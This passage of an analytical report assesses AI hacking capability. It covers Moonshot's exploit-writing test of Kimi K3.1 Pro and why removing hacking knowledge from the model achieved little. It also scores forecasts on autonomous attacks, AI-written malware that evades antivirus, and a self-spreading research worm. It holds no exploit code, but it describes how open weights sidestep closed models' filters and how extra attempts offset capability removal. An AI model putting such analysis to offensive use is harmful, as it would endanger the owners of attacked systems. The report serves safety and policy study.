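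Maier (2026) describes the company's test in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model gets a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It must then write an exploit that lets it run arbitrary code with the software's usual protections switched on. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

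| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, released just over three months earlier. Even that may overstate its effect, because the test may have been small. The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. If Moonshot used 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rise from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

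An attacker could also compensate by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model's 81% success rate within three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, and a fifth attempt would raise its total above 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the model would probably still fail at some of them.

Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability partly to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, so the training included some deliberate practice. Maier writes instead that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad coding data. The model still scored high after those tasks were removed, which suggests that most of the ability comes from general coding skill.

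Removing knowledge from a model is likely to work even less well for payloads than for exploits. Exploit writing draws on specialised knowledge that a developer can try to filter out, but payloads consist mostly of code that legitimate software also uses, so removing that knowledge would make the model worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot's test didn't cover payloads.

Moonshot argued that the release wouldn't extend what attackers can do, because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better, and that defenders would benefit too. Maier considers this a serious argument but notes that it depends on a test only Moonshot can run. AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months, despite the removal. Moonshot's comparison also leaves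 out the closed models' safeguards, and an attacker who couldn't get past Anthropic's filters gained a good deal from the release.

Few attackers could run the model at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is about the same size. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size would take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the research worm needed only one. A well-funded group could rent such hardware, and criminals have already stolen access to powerful GPUs, so the size mostly keeps out casual users. Smaller models also tend to catch up with larger ones over time.

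### Forecasts compared with events

Cotra made the most precise forecast that can now be checked. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year (her median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software already seemed "much too conservative". METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her median. She may still have been right that her forecast was too conservative, since the harder tasks probably make 27 hours an underestimate on the scale she had in mind.

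The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected has not happened yet. The doubling time is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year, the same rate as at the start of the year. The forecast allowed until 2027 for the slowdown, so it could still prove correct.

AISI didn't present its eight-month doubling time as a forecast, but anyone who had used it as one in November 2025 would have been wrong within three months. This is the best reason not to project any of these rates far ahead. Doubling every eight months gives 2.8 times growth in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months gives ten times. A single revision of AISI's estimate moved the yearly growth it implies almost halfway from the lower figure to the higher one.

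Forecasts about malware and attacks are less precise. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that AI could generate malware able to evade current security filters, but only if it was trained on good exploit data. It thought some highly capable states might have enough malware to train such a model. This condition was too strict, at least for static signatures. In experiments by Pa Pa and colleagues in 2023, ordinary commercial models without such training produced malware that most antivirus engines missed, and Roedig and colleagues' coding tool evaded each new set of rules. The Centre's caution looks more justified for behavioural detection, because the newest models have improved least at evasion.

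In its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the Centre expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which was already down to days. Researchers had working AI-written exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day, which fits this forecast well. The Centre also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would stay involved.

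With less than a month of 2026 left, that second forecast has roughly held for real attacks, but only just. Google has found a framework that turned patches into exploits and launched them without human involvement, and TrendAI Research has described agents working from the first break-in to the theft of data. In the known cases, people still chose the goals, and the agents mostly relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and existing malware, so it is debatable whether the attacks were "advanced". Models have gone further in the laboratory, where GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 runs and the worm built by Guan and colleagues spread for a week without human direction.

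The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was more cautious and left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI, which is still unsettled. The report also found that AI can help at several steps of an attack, and the autumn's attacks are stronger evidence for this than anything available when the report came out in February.

Forecasts can be scored exactly only for tasks with a checkable result, and on those tasks the trend has been a fairly good guide for about a year ahead. Applied to malware, the trend suggests that models will write larger working programs with less supervision during 2027, and that open-weight models will follow within months. It doesn't support a similar forecast of how much of that malware will survive on defended machines, because neither METR's tasks nor AISI's measure this.
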